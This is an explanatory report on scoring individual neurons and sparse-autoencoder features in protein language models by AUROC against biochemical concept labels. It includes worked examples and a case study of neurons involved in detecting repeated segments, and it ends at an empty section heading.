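# Scoring single neurons by AUROC against biochemical concepts in protein and other sequence models

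## Neurons, protein sequences and concept labels

A protein language model is a neural network that predicts hidden amino acids in protein sequences. It contains thousands of units called neurons, or well over a hundred thousand in the larger models, and each neuron outputs one number at every position of a protein. To learn what a neuron responds to, researchers often take a list of biochemical concepts, such as "positively charged" or "zinc finger", and check whether the neuron's output is higher at positions with each concept than at positions without it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a random position with the concept gets a higher output than a random position without it. A neuron scores 1.0 if its output is higher at every position with the concept than at any position without it, and about 0.5 if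 its output is unrelated to the concept.

### Protein sequences as training text

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Cells build nearly all proteins from the same 20 kinds, and biologists write each kind as a letter, so a protein can be written as a string. Green fluorescent protein (GFP), for example, begins MSKGEELFTG. The amino acids differ in their side chains, the groups of atoms that give each one its size, charge and chemistry. A residue is one amino acid at a particular position in a particular protein, such as the glycine (G) at position 4 of GFP. GFP has 238 residues, fewer than the average of about 363 across the 576,073 entries in the November 2026 release of Swiss-Prot, a protein database that UniProt (2026) maintains.

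Developers train a protein language model by hiding some of the letters in a sequence and having the network predict them from the rest. *ESM Cambrian*, a page by Biohub, the research organisation that releases the current ESM models, illustrates this with GFP. The model is given MSK_EEL_TG_VPILVELD and must predict G, F and V. The training includes no labels for charge, folding or function. But evolution mostly keeps the mutations that leave a protein working, so the statistics of sequences carry traces of chemistry and function, and the network predicts better if it uses them.

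Most of the studies below use one of three models from the ESM family. ESM-2 is the oldest. ESM-3 was trained on protein structures and functional annotations as well as sequences. ESM-C (ESM Cambrian) was trained on sequences alone, about 2.8 billion according to Biohub (2026), and comes in sizes from 300 million to 6 billion parameters. All three treat each residue as one token, the basic unit of input, and add special tokens at the start and end of the chain.

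These models process sequences in both directions, so what the network computes at a residue depends on that residue's letter and the letters on either side. For example, two glycines in the same protein enter the first layer with identical vectors and leave it with different ones. Most scoring studies also leave the residue unmasked, so the amino acid's identity is available to every neuron from the start.

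### What a neuron computes

ESM models are transformers. They represent each residue as a vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The vector has 1,152 numbers in the 600-million-parameter ESM-C, which has 36 layers. Within a layer, attention first moves information between residues. A feed-forward network, or MLP, which contains the neurons, then processes each residue separately.

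In the plain version of this part, which Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, take as standard, a neuron computes a weighted sum of the residue's vector and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. ESM-3 and ESM-C use a gated version called SwiGLU, which comes from Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). Here a neuron computes two weighted sums and multiplies them, after passing one of them through a function called Swish:

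$$a_i = \mathrm{Swish}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In this formula, $x$ is the normalised residual-stream vector of one residue, $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the neuron's two weight vectors, and $a_i$ is its activation at that residue. The neuron then adds $a_i v_i$ to the residual stream, where $v_i$ is its output vector. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how protein models detect repeated segments, also defines a neuron as one scalar in the activation vector $a$.

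A neuron's weights are the same for every residue of every protein, and only $x$ changes. Each neuron therefore produces one number per residue, or 238 numbers for GFP. Pomerants and colleagues report that 3,510 neurons make up 3.17% of all neurons in the 600-million-parameter ESM-C, which implies a total of about 110,000. A single pass of GFP through the model thus produces about 26 million activations. A scoring study analyzes these activations one neuron at a time, usually over thousands of proteins.

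The activation can be positive or negative because Swish of the gate sum is multiplied by another sum, which can take either sign. Swish acts roughly as a gate that passes a large positive sum on almost unchanged and turns a large negative sum into almost nothing. If the gate sum is 3 and the other sum is 2, the activation is 5.7. Changing the other sum to −2 makes the activation −5.7. With a gate sum of −5, both results shrink to less than 0.1 in size. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that Swish can also reverse the sign of the other sum, because it dips slightly below zero for small negative inputs. For example, a gate sum of −1 gives a weak activation of −0.54 if the other sum is 2.

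In ESM-2, a neuron's activation is the output of the GELU function, which never falls below about −0.17. Large activations are therefore always positive, and it makes sense to count a neuron as having fired when its activation is above zero, as Feldhus and Kopf do. This rule fails for ESM-3 and ESM-C, whose neurons can also have large negative activations. Pomerants and colleagues show that neuron 788 in layer 8 of ESM-3 is strongly positive on phenylalanine and strongly negative on tyrosine, two amino acids that differ by a single oxygen atom.

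The sign of a neuron's activation is arbitrary. Gerstner and Schütze note that reversing the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ reverses the sign of every activation without changing what the neuron contributes to the model. A neuron whose activation drops sharply on the labelled residues therefore detects them just as well as one whose activation rises, so a scoring procedure has to allow for both.

### Superposition and the other units one can score

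A single neuron can activate on several unrelated kinds of input, and interpretability researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by using a direction in activation space for each concept and letting the directions overlap.

For example, a two-dimensional space can hold three concepts if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Projecting onto a concept's own direction gives 1 when that concept is present and −0.5 when one of the others is, so a later layer can tell the three apart as long as they seldom occur together. The two coordinates, each of which is a neuron, do not match the concepts one to one. The second coordinate is 0 for the first concept, 0.87 for the second and −0.87 for the third, so high values indicate the second concept and low values the third. With more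 concepts in the same space, some have no coordinate that singles them out. A neuron that scores high on one concept may therefore also respond to others, and a concept on which every neuron scores poorly may still be present as a combination of neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to unpack such combinations. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activation vector $x$ as a sum of many possible directions, few of which are active at once:

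$$x \approx b + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a learned direction, $b$ is a constant vector, and $f_j(x)$ is the activation of feature $j$. The training loss penalises both reconstruction error and feature activity, so most of the $f_j$ are zero at any residue. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs with 10,240 features on the 320-dimensional residual stream of the smallest ESM-2 model. An SAE feature, like a neuron, gives one number per residue, so one can score it against a concept in the same way.

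The same goes for a single dimension of the residual stream. Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, score feed-forward neurons, residual-stream dimensions, SAE features and units from a generative model of the activations, and treat all four as different coordinate systems for the same residues. The information about a residue may be much the same in each system, although the axes differ.

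Papers in this literature use the word "neuron" in different ways. Simon and Zou use it for the 320 residual-stream dimensions. They found at most 46 of these per layer that clearly matched a known biological concept, compared with up to 2,548 SAE features, and they take the gap as strong evidence for superposition. They may well be right, but one can infer little from the count of 46 about feed-forward neurons, which Pomerants and colleagues found to be often interpretable without any SAE. In this report, "neuron" always means a feed-forward neuron, and "unit" means any scalar read off a model.

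### Labels from the amino acid and labels from the protein

Computing a score also requires a concept label, a yes-or-no mark on every residue. Some labels depend only on the amino acid, and Pomerants and colleagues use well over a hundred of these. Most of them (110) cover groups of amino acids that can substitute for one another according to BLOSUM62, a matrix that scores replacements by evolutionary patterns. Another 20 stand for the single amino acids, and a smaller set draws on the physicochemical classes of IMGT, an immunogenetics database. Their class of positively charged residues consists of arginine, lysine and histidine (R, K and H). The volume classes run from very small (A, G and S) to very large (F, W and Y), and the label for an aromatic ring covers F, W, Y and H. Applying such a label requires only a table with 20 rows, which works for any sequence, including a random one.

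The other kind depends on the protein. Here the main source is Swiss-Prot, the part of the UniProt database that human curators have reviewed. Its entries record which stretches of a chain do what, and some of the annotation types that UniProt defines come up again and again in scoring studies:

| Annotation | Residues it marks |
|---|---|
| Active site | Amino acids that take a direct part in an enzyme's activity |
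| Binding site | The place where a chemical group, such as a metal ion or a coenzyme, attaches |
| Disulfide bond | Cysteines that pair up in a sulfur-sulfur bond |
| Motif | A short stretch of biological interest, at most 20 amino acids long |
| Domain | A modular unit of the protein, often a hundred residues or more |
| Signal peptide | A stretch that directs the protein towards secretion |

An annotation gives positions in the chain, so one can turn it into a label by marking every residue inside the stretch "yes" and all others "no". Simon and Zou did this for 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins and evaluated 433 concepts. Hinjos and Urcelay used 20,000 proteins, required more labelled residues per concept, and kept 110 concepts. One of several problems with such labels is that a "no" can mean only that no curator has annotated the residue yet.

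Cysteine shows the difference between the two kinds of label. The label "cysteine" applies to every C in every protein, while "disulfide bond" applies only to some of them, and a neuron needs information about the rest of the chain to pick those out. Two helix labels are easier to confuse. Pomerants and colleagues' concept "alpha helix former" covers eight amino acids that tend to stabilise helices, the spiral segments found in many proteins. It is a label of the first kind, so it marks an alanine whether or not the alanine sits in a helix. Swiss-Prot's "helix" annotation marks the residues that are in one.

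High scores are easier to get on labels that can be read directly from the input, such as amino acid identity. Hinjos and Urcelay left single amino acids out of their concept set for this reason, calling them trivially decodable. Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2, which destroys what the model had learned, and trained SAEs on the shuffled network. Hundreds of the resulting features still matched individual amino acids, but none matched a biological annotation from Swiss-Prot. A unit that detects tryptophan is therefore not evidence that the model has learned any biochemistry.

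The label for whether a residue lies in a repeated segment depends on the surrounding sequence, but an algorithm can assign it without a curator. Other labels describe whole proteins. *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models* (2025) describes one unit of an ESM-2 model as activating strongly for flagellin, a protein of bacterial flagella. Such a description does not specify which residues the unit responds to.

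### Three questions behind one score

Pomerants and colleagues report a neuron in layer 35 of ESM-3 with an AUROC of 0.963 for the aromatic-ring label. Calling it "the aromatic neuron" conflates three questions, only one of which can be answered from the AUROC.

Does the neuron separate the labelled residues from the others? Yes, on the proteins in that dataset. This is what AUROC measures.

It is less clear whether the neuron represents the concept, because it can separate the labelled residues by responding to something that only correlates with the label. Signal peptides sit at the start of the chain, so a neuron that responds to any residue near the start would score well on them even if it carried no information about secretion. Even if the neuron tracks the concept itself, superposition makes it unclear whether the model represents the concept in this neuron, in a combination of many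 neurons, or in several places at once.

A neuron's AUROC against a concept label does not show whether the model uses the neuron's activation as a sign of the concept when it predicts amino acids. The neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream, but later layers may not use that vector or may cancel it. Testing this requires changing the activation and measuring the effect on the predictions. Feldhus and Kopf distinguish input-based evaluation, which looks at what makes a unit activate, from output-based evaluation, which intervenes on the unit. AUROC against a concept label is entirely input-based. *RumiFold* (2026), which labels the SAE features of a protein-folding model against Swiss-Prot, calls its labels "descriptions and not causal tests".

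A unit's detection score does not show how strongly the unit influences the model's output. Hinjos and Urcelay took the SAE feature that best detected zinc fingers, small structures in which two cysteines and two histidines hold a zinc ion. Its F1, a measure of detection accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.907. When they forced the feature to high values while the model generated new sequences, none of the sequences contained a complete zinc finger. The model may still use the feature. Their method pushed every position in the same way, which can hardly produce the particular residues at particular distances that a zinc finger needs.

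## Computing AUROC for one neuron and one concept

Scoring one neuron against one concept requires the neuron's activation and the concept label at every residue in a set of proteins. One can compute AUROC from the ROC curve, by comparing pairs of residues, or from ranks, and the result is the same.

### From activations to a curve

The researcher runs the proteins through the model and records the neuron's activation at each residue. Hinjos and Urcelay drop the activations at the start and end tokens, which are not residues. The researcher then splits the residues by label. AUROC is undefined if either group is empty.

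A residue counts as detected if its activation is at least a threshold $t$. The true-positive rate is the fraction of labelled residues detected, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of unlabelled residues detected. As the threshold falls from above the highest activation to the lowest one, both rates rise from 0 to 1. Plotting the true-positive rate (vertical) against the false-positive rate (horizontal) gives the ROC curve, and AUROC is the area under it. The rates change only when the threshold passes an observed activation, so it is enough to try each distinct value once, as Pomerants and colleagues do.

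This example uses the first ten residues of GFP, MSKGEELFTG. The label "alpha helix former" applies to five of them (M, K, E, E and L). The table lists made-up activations from highest to lowest, with the true and false positive rates for a threshold at each value. The last column ranks the residues from lowest to highest activation.

| Residue | Activation | Labelled | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Rank |
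|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 2.9 | yes | 0.2 | 0 | 10 |
| L7 | 2.1 | yes | 0.4 | 0 | 9 |
| E6 | 1.6 | yes | 0.6 | 0 | 8 |
| F8 | 1.2 | no | 0.6 | 0.2 | 7 |
| K3 | 0.7 | yes | 0.8 | 0.4 | 5.5 |
| T9 | 0.7 | no | 0.8 | 0.4 | 5.5 |
| S2 | 0.3 | no | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4 |
| M1 | −0.2 | yes | 1.0 | 0.6 | 3 |
| G4 | −0.4 | no | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2 |
| G10 | −0.9 | no | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

The three highest activations belong to labelled residues, so the curve first rises straight up to 0.6. Each unlabelled residue then moves it 0.2 to the right and adds a strip of area beneath it. The strip for F8 has a height of 0.6 and an area of 0.12. K3 and T9 have the same activation, so the curve moves right and rises from 0.6 to 0.8 in a single step. Points are usually joined by straight lines, as in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018), which gives the strip for T9 an average height of 0.7 and an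 area of 0.14. The strips for S2, G4 and G10 add 0.16, 0.20 and 0.20, for a total of 0.82.

### The same number from pairs and from ranks

The pairwise definition needs no curve. It compares every labelled residue $p$ with every unlabelled residue $q$, and gives one point if $p$ has the higher activation and half a point for a tie:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{p}\sum_{q}\Big(\mathbf{1}[a_p > a_q] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[a_p = a_q]\Big)$$

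$n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled residues, $a_p$ and $a_q$ are the neuron's activations at the two residues, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The example has 25 pairs. E5, L7 and E6 each have a higher activation than all five unlabelled residues, which gives 15 points. K3 has a higher activation than three of them and ties with T9, which gives 3.5 points, and M1 has a higher activation than two, which gives 2. The total is 20.5 points out of 25, or 0.82.

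The height of the curve above an unlabelled residue's strip is the fraction of labelled residues with a higher activation, which is three out of five for F8. The area is therefore the average of this fraction over all unlabelled residues, which is the pairwise score. At a tie, the sloping line counts the tied labelled residue as half. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) proves the same identity by integration for continuous scores, where ties have probability zero.

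Comparing all pairs is slow on real data. A million residues with 10,000 labelled ones make 9.9 billion pairs. The rank formula needs only one sort:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{R_+ - n_+(n_+ + 1)/2}{n_+ n_-}$$

$R_+$ is the sum of the labelled residues' ranks, counted from the lowest activation. Residues with equal activations each get the average of the ranks they occupy. In the example, K3 and T9 are tied for ranks 5 and 6, so each gets 5.5. The labelled residues' ranks add up to 10 + 9 + 8 + 5.5 + 3 = 35.5. Subtracting 5 × 6 / 2 = 15 leaves 20.5, as before.

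The subtraction is necessary because a residue's rank includes comparisons with labelled residues. The rank is 1, plus the number of residues below it, plus half the number of others tied with it. If the labelled residues were ranked only among themselves, their ranks would always add up to 1 + 2 + … + $n_+$, or $n_+(n_+ + 1)/2$. Subtracting this sum leaves only the comparisons with unlabelled residues.

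The numerator is the Mann–Whitney statistic $U$, from a standard test of whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another (also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test). *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) traces the link between AUROC and $U$ to a 1982 paper by Hanley and McNeil, and also gives ties half credit. $U$ can be computed from the neuron's ranks, which do not depend on the label, so one sort per neuron is enough for any number of concepts, as long as they all use the same set of residues.

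### Ties and units that are mostly zero

Giving the single tie in the example no credit would lower the score only from 0.82 to 0.80. Ties are uncommon among the gated neurons of ESM-3 and ESM-C, whose activations are products of two continuous quantities, but they do appear when researchers store activations with few digits. Hinjos and Urcelay store theirs as 16-bit numbers, a format with only 1,024 different values between 1 and 2, so a large dataset will contain many repeats.

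Ties are common for sparse autoencoder features because they are exactly zero at most residues. So are neurons in models that use ReLU, a function that replaces every negative sum with zero. Suppose a feature is active on 60% of labelled residues and 1% of unlabelled ones, with similar strength in both groups. Both activations are then zero in 39.6% of all pairs. Counting each of these ties as half gives the correct AUROC of 0.795. Counting them as zero would give 0.597, and counting them as one would give 0.993.

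Both errors are easy to make. A program that walks down the sorted list one residue at a time, without grouping equal values, can give any result between 0.597 and 0.993, depending on how the sort arranged the zeros. If the input file lists labelled residues first and the sort keeps that order, the feature looks almost perfect. Ranking functions can also cause errors, because many have an option to give all tied values the lowest rank of their group. On a feature that is zero at all ten residues of the example, that option makes $R_+ = 5$ and the AUROC −0.4, which is impossible.

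Some published definitions omit the half credit for ties. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf et al., 2023) introduced AUROC labelling for neurons in image models with a formula that counts only the pairs in which the labelled input has the strictly higher activation. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer et al., 2024), a method for testing descriptions of image neurons, uses the same formula. The omission has little effect when activations are rarely equal. But applied literally to a feature that never activates, the formula gives 0 instead of 0.5. A researcher who interprets scores near 0 as detection by low values would then mistake a dead feature for a perfect detector.

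### Neurons that mark a concept by low values

If every activation in the worked example changes sign, the neuron separates the residues just as well, but its AUROC becomes 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. Researchers handle this in several ways, and the choice affects which neurons rank highest.

**Raw AUROC** is computed in the same direction for every unit, so values near 1 mean the unit is higher on the concept and values near 0 mean it is lower. In *Arrow plot*, Silva-Fortes, Turkman and Sousa (2012) used it to compare the activity of 4,026 genes in lymphomas and normal blood cells. They selected 68 genes with scores of at least 0.9 and 90 with scores of at most 0.1, so looking only at the highest scores would have missed the larger group. Some neuroscientists subtract 0.5 so that the sign shows the direction. *Evidence accumulation from experience and observation in the cingulate cortex*, a study of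 brain cells, reports scores this way, from −0.5 to 0.5.

**Folded AUROC** is the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. *Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data* justifies it by noting that changing the variable's sign turns a score below 0.5 into one above 0.5. *Dynamics of mesoscale brain network during visual discrimination learning* rescales it to run from 0 to 1, as 2 × |AUROC − 0.5|. The worked example scores 0.64 on that scale and 0.82 on the folded one, so scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same scale.

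Folding inflates the scores of unrelated neurons because it turns every chance deviation from 0.5 into an upward one. With 20 labelled residues and thousands of unlabelled ones, a neuron unrelated to the concept averages 0.50 on raw AUROC but about 0.55 after folding, if the residues are independent. pROC, an R package for ROC analysis, can introduce the same bias because by default it chooses the direction by comparing the medians of the two groups. pROC's *Frequently asked questions* warn that this pushes the average score on randomised data above 0.5, and advise users to set the direction themselves.

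**A sign rule** looks at whether the neuron's activations on the labelled residues are mostly positive or mostly negative. Pomerants and colleagues, for example, use AUROC in the positive case and 1 − AUROC in the negative one. The idea is that zero has a meaning for a neuron, since a neuron with an activation of zero adds nothing to the residual stream. To get a high score under this rule, a neuron has to be further from zero on the labelled residues than on the others, in the direction that most of the labelled residues take. The three conventions can disagree sharply:

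| Neuron | Raw | Folded | Sign rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Worked example, all signs reversed | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Labelled residues near 0.1, others near 0.5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Labelled residues near −0.1, others near −0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 40% of labelled residues strongly positive, all other residues slightly negative | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

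In the third and fourth rows, the neuron is active nearly everywhere except on the concept. Folding gives it a perfect score, while the sign rule gives it the worst possible score. Both are defensible, because the concept can be read perfectly from the neuron, but it would be odd to say that the neuron fires on it. The last row shows a weakness of the sign rule. GELU neurons, as in ESM-2, are often slightly negative when they are off. Most of the labelled residues in this row are in that state, so the rule reverses the neuron even though its activation clearly rises on part of the concept. The rule works much better for gated neurons, which have large activations on both sides of zero.

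The sign rule also adds less upward bias than folding when a neuron's activations lie mostly on one side of zero, because the sign then rarely depends on which residues carry the label. When the activations are centred on zero, the rule behaves almost like folding.

A cleaner solution is to choose the direction on some proteins and compute the score on others. Hinjos and Urcelay do this with a one-variable logistic regression, which turns an activation into a predicted probability of the label. This probability either rises or falls steadily with the activation, so it ranks the residues in the same order as the activation or in reverse. The score on the held-out proteins is therefore AUROC or 1 − AUROC, with the direction fixed in advance, so an unrelated neuron again averages 0.5.

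### Size of response and two-sided responses

AUROC depends only on the order of the activations. If E5 in the worked example had an activation of 290 instead of 2.9, the score would still be 0.82. A neuron that outputs 0.0011 on every labelled residue and 0.0010 on all the rest scores 1.0, and so does one that outputs 50 and 0. This makes AUROC robust to outliers and allows comparison between neurons whose activations differ in scale. But a neuron can also get a perfect score from differences too small to matter to the rest of the model.

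Kopf and colleagues therefore also report the mean activation difference, which is the difference between the two group means divided by the standard deviation of the comparison group. In the worked example it is 1.5, and changing E5 to 290 raises it to about 70. A single residue can dominate this measure, which is a good reason to report it alongside AUROC rather than instead of it. It also doesn't measure how much the neuron contributes to the residual stream, which depends on the raw activation and the length of the neuron's output vector.

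Because AUROC uses only the order of activations, it can also miss a concept that pushes them in both directions. Suppose half the labelled residues have higher activations than every unlabelled residue, and the other half have lower activations than every unlabelled residue. The labelled residue then ranks higher in half of all labelled–unlabelled pairs, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as for a neuron unrelated to the concept. Folding does not help, since 1 − 0.5 is also 0.5. The ESM-3 neuron that is strongly positive on phenylalanine and strongly negative on tyrosine would have this problem with any label that covers both.

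Silva-Fortes and colleagues looked for this pattern in their lymphoma data by computing both AUROC and the overlap coefficient, the area shared by the two groups' distribution curves. The coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that do not overlap. They found 20 genes with an AUROC between 0.41 and 0.59 and an overlap below 0.5. For one of them, CLK3 kinase, the AUROC was exactly 0.500 and the overlap 0.495. All 20 genes had more than one peak in the distribution for at least one group. Some of these genes may have met the criteria by chance, because the study had only 14 normal samples and 20 lymphomas and used cut-offs that the researchers call arbitrary. Scoring studies on protein models have far more residues than this study had samples, so a histogram of a neuron's activations in the two groups will usually show whether the pattern is present. Computing AUROC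 on the absolute value of the activation also detects a neuron that responds strongly in both directions.

More commonly, a neuron responds to only part of a concept. If its activations on 10% of the labelled residues are higher than on any other residue, and its activations on the remaining 90% have the same distribution as on unlabelled residues, its AUROC is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A neuron that responds perfectly to zinc-binding residues could get a similar score on the broader label "binding site".

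### Labels that belong to a whole protein

Some labels, such as "enzyme" or "flagellin", apply to a protein as a whole. For these, one can pool the activations within each protein into one number and compute AUROC over proteins. Copying the label to every residue instead would make a protein of 1,000 residues count ten times as much as one of 100. Bykov and colleagues average over image positions by default and mention the maximum as another option.

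The mean and maximum activation behave differently when only a short stretch of the protein matters. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a ten-residue motif and 0 elsewhere. Its maximum is 5 whatever the protein's length, but its mean is 0.5 in a protein of 100 residues and 0.05 in one of 1,000, where small fluctuations along the rest of the chain could easily obscure the motif's contribution. For properties that build up along the whole chain, such as average hydrophobicity, the mean is the natural choice, and Hinjos and Urcelay use it for their ten whole-protein properties.

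Max pooling tends to give longer proteins higher scores because they offer more chances for a high value. Suppose a neuron's activations are pure noise, independent and with the same distribution at every residue. A 600-residue protein then has a higher maximum than a 300-residue protein with probability 600/900. If all labelled proteins have 600 residues and all others have 300, this neuron gets an AUROC of 0.67 after max pooling, even though it carries no information. Mean pooling would give it about 0.5.

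Mean pooling has the opposite problem with neurons that respond to something every protein has once. A neuron with an activation of 1 on the first 20 residues of any chain, and 0 elsewhere, has a mean of 0.067 in the shorter proteins and 0.033 in the longer ones. Its AUROC for the same label is 0, or 1 after folding, although it responds only to the start of the chain. Under max pooling, all proteins tie and its AUROC is 0.5. Hinjos and Urcelay test molecular weight, among other properties. Molecular weight is nearly proportional to length, so such a neuron's mean activation could predict it very well.

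Summing the activations instead of averaging them makes the result depend even more directly on protein length. Hinjos and Urcelay make this point about net charge, which is a sum over residues, and divide it by length before ranking proteins by it. A quick check for any whole-protein label is to compute the AUROC using protein length as the score in place of the neuron's activation.

Max pooling can also prevent folding from correcting for a neuron's direction. With mean pooling, reversing the neuron's sign negates its mean, so the AUROC becomes 1 minus its old value and folding works as usual. Reversing the sign does not simply negate the maximum. If a gated neuron marks a concept with one strongly negative activation, max pooling discards that activation, and folding cannot recover it later. Keeping it requires pooling the minimum as well, or taking absolute values first.

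## A full scoring study: neurons that help protein models detect repeats

Many proteins contain a segment that occurs twice in the same chain. These repeats often arise when an error in DNA copying duplicates part of a gene. The copies are identical at first and diverge as mutations accumulate. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Kesten-Pomeranz and colleagues studied how ESM-3 and ESM-C recognise such repeats. As one step, they selected the neurons that matter most for this task and scored each against a fixed set of concepts.

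### The repeat task

The researchers hide one residue in one copy of a repeat and have the model predict it. In one of their examples, the copies are RLRHQLSFYG_PFALG and KLRHQLSFYGVAFALG. The missing residue is V, which the model can find by lining up the two copies.

The proteins come from UniRef50, a database of clustered protein sequences. RADAR, an algorithm that aligns a sequence with itself, located the repeats. The neuron scores are based on approximate repeats, whose copies differ by substitutions at up to half of positions. The hidden residue is always the same in both copies but sits next to a substitution, which makes it harder to predict by matching its immediate neighbours. ESM-3 predicts 79.0% of these residues correctly and ESM-C 79.7%. Both models reach at least 99% when the copies are identical.

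Short, heavily mutated repeats cause most of the errors. With substitutions at 25–50% of positions, ESM-3 is right 45% of the time in repeats of up to 10 residues and 96% of the time in repeats of 26 or more. The researchers analysed only proteins on which the model's average accuracy was above 80%, so the hardest repeats are largely missing from the neuron scores.

### Choosing the neurons

ESM-3 has about 200,000 neurons, and most have little effect on this task. To find the ones that do, Kesten-Pomeranz and colleagues made a corrupted version of each protein. They left the copy with the hidden residue unchanged and replaced every amino acid in the other copy with the most similar one. For example, KLRHQLSFYGVAFALG becomes RIKYEIAYFAISYSIA.

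A neuron is important if replacing its activation on the original protein with its activation on the corrupted one changes the log-probability of the correct amino acid. Testing every neuron this way would take a separate run for each, so the researchers estimated the effect using attribution patching with integrated gradients. This method multiplies the change in activation by the average gradient of the log-probability over five steps between the two inputs.

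They then tested how much of the model's performance survives when only the most important parts keep their original activations and everything else takes its corrupted value. The measure is called faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{L_{\text{kept}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{full}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The three $L$ values are the average log-probabilities of the correct amino acid with only the chosen parts intact, with nothing intact, and with the whole model intact. If these are −0.8, −3.2 and −0.2, faithfulness is 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.80. The researchers first found a set of attention heads and feed-forward layers with a faithfulness of 85%. Within those layers, they kept the highest-ranked neurons needed to reach a faithfulness of about 80%. These were 2.8% of the neurons per layer in ESM-3 and 7.6% in ESM-C.

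They repeated the selection on five random samples of proteins and kept the neurons selected in at least four. That left 3,394 neurons in ESM-3 (1.7% of the total) and 3,510 in ESM-C (3.17%). These were only 36% of the ESM-3 neurons and 18% of the ESM-C neurons selected in at least one sample. The researchers suggest that the selection varied between samples because some neurons matter only for particular proteins and because keeping a fixed percentage per layer adds noise.

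Because of this selection, a count such as "most neurons match a single amino acid" applies to neurons that consistently help with repeats and may not hold for the other 97–98% of the model.

### The concept set

The definitions add up to 166 concepts:

| Type | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Single amino acids | 20 | glycine |
| BLOSUM62 groups | 110 | D, E and N |
| IMGT classes | 25 | hydrophobic; very small; hydrogen donor |
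| Aromatic ring | 1 | F, H, W and Y |
| Secondary-structure propensities | 4 | helix breaker (G and P) |
| Repeat concepts | 2 | any residue in the repeat; the residue aligned with the hidden one |
| Special tokens | 4 | start token; mask token |

BLOSUM62 gives each pair of amino acids a score that is positive if they replace each other in related proteins more often than expected by chance, zero if about as often, and negative if less often. Kesten-Pomeranz and colleagues made a concept of every group of amino acids in which all pairs score zero or higher. Working through the matrix gives 46 pairs, 41 groups of three, 19 of four and 4 of five. Proline has a negative score with every other amino acid, so it belongs to no group.

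The 25 IMGT classes cover polarity, hydropathy (how strongly a side chain attracts or repels water), volume, chemical type, charge and hydrogen bonding. Some classes differ only slightly. For example, the concept set includes two aliphatic groups from IMGT's *The 37 amino acid groups*, one with A, G, I, L, P and V and another with only A, I, L and V.

The propensity concepts, which also depend only on the amino acid, are "alpha helix former", "beta sheet former", "turn former" and "helix breaker".

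Several concepts have the same members. For example, aspartate and glutamate (D and E) make up the acidic class, the negatively charged class, the hydrogen-acceptor class and one of the BLOSUM62 groups. In such cases, the researchers count a matching neuron under BLOSUM62, so that category includes neurons that charge or size would describe equally well.

The researchers also looked at neuron activations before settling on the concept definitions. They narrowed IMGT's uncharged class to S, T, N, Q and Y because they saw that the full class produced many false negatives. They separated glycine and proline from the turn formers, partly because important neurons in ESM-3 often responded to those two. This is a sensible way to find good descriptions, but it makes high scores less surprising than they would be for concepts chosen in advance.

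### How they computed the scores

The scoring data contain about 3,000 approximate repeats. Kesten-Pomeranz and colleagues left out 16 sequences that had more than one suitable repeat. They computed AUROC for each neuron and concept, using their sign rule to reverse the score of a neuron that is mostly negative on the concept. They then assigned each neuron to the concept with the highest score.

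Some tokens have no clear label, and the researchers removed these from both groups:

- For amino-acid and biochemical concepts, they removed the mask tokens. A mask token hides the amino acid, so it is neither a fair positive nor a fair negative example.
- For the repeat concepts, they removed any other repeats that RADAR had found in the protein. The model may recognise these too, and counting them as unlabelled would penalise a neuron for being right.
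- They also removed a margin of two residues around each repeat boundary, because neurons often activated on residues next to the boundary.

The researchers applied two AUROC cut-offs after scoring. A neuron needed at least 0.99 to count as a match for a special token or for the residue aligned with the hidden one, because neurons with lower scores were not reliably specific to these concepts. For example, each protein has only one aligned residue, so in a protein of 200 residues, an AUROC of 0.98 would still leave an average of about four residues with higher activations than the aligned one. The researchers used a cut-off of 0.75 when they compared the two models and when they measured the importance of groups of neurons.

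The 0.75 cut-off is fairly loose. Glycine makes up about 60% of all glycine and proline residues, so a neuron that detects glycine perfectly and ignores proline would score about 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80 on "helix breaker". Assigning each neuron to its best match prevents this mistake, because the same neuron scores 1.0 on "glycine", but a neuron can still be mislabelled if the right concept is missing from the set.

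As a baseline, the researchers replaced each concept's tokens with the same number of random tokens and recorded each neuron's highest score across all concepts. Scoring above this baseline shows that a neuron's activation is related to some label, which is an easy test to pass for neurons that receive the amino acid as input.

### Scores by layer and type of concept

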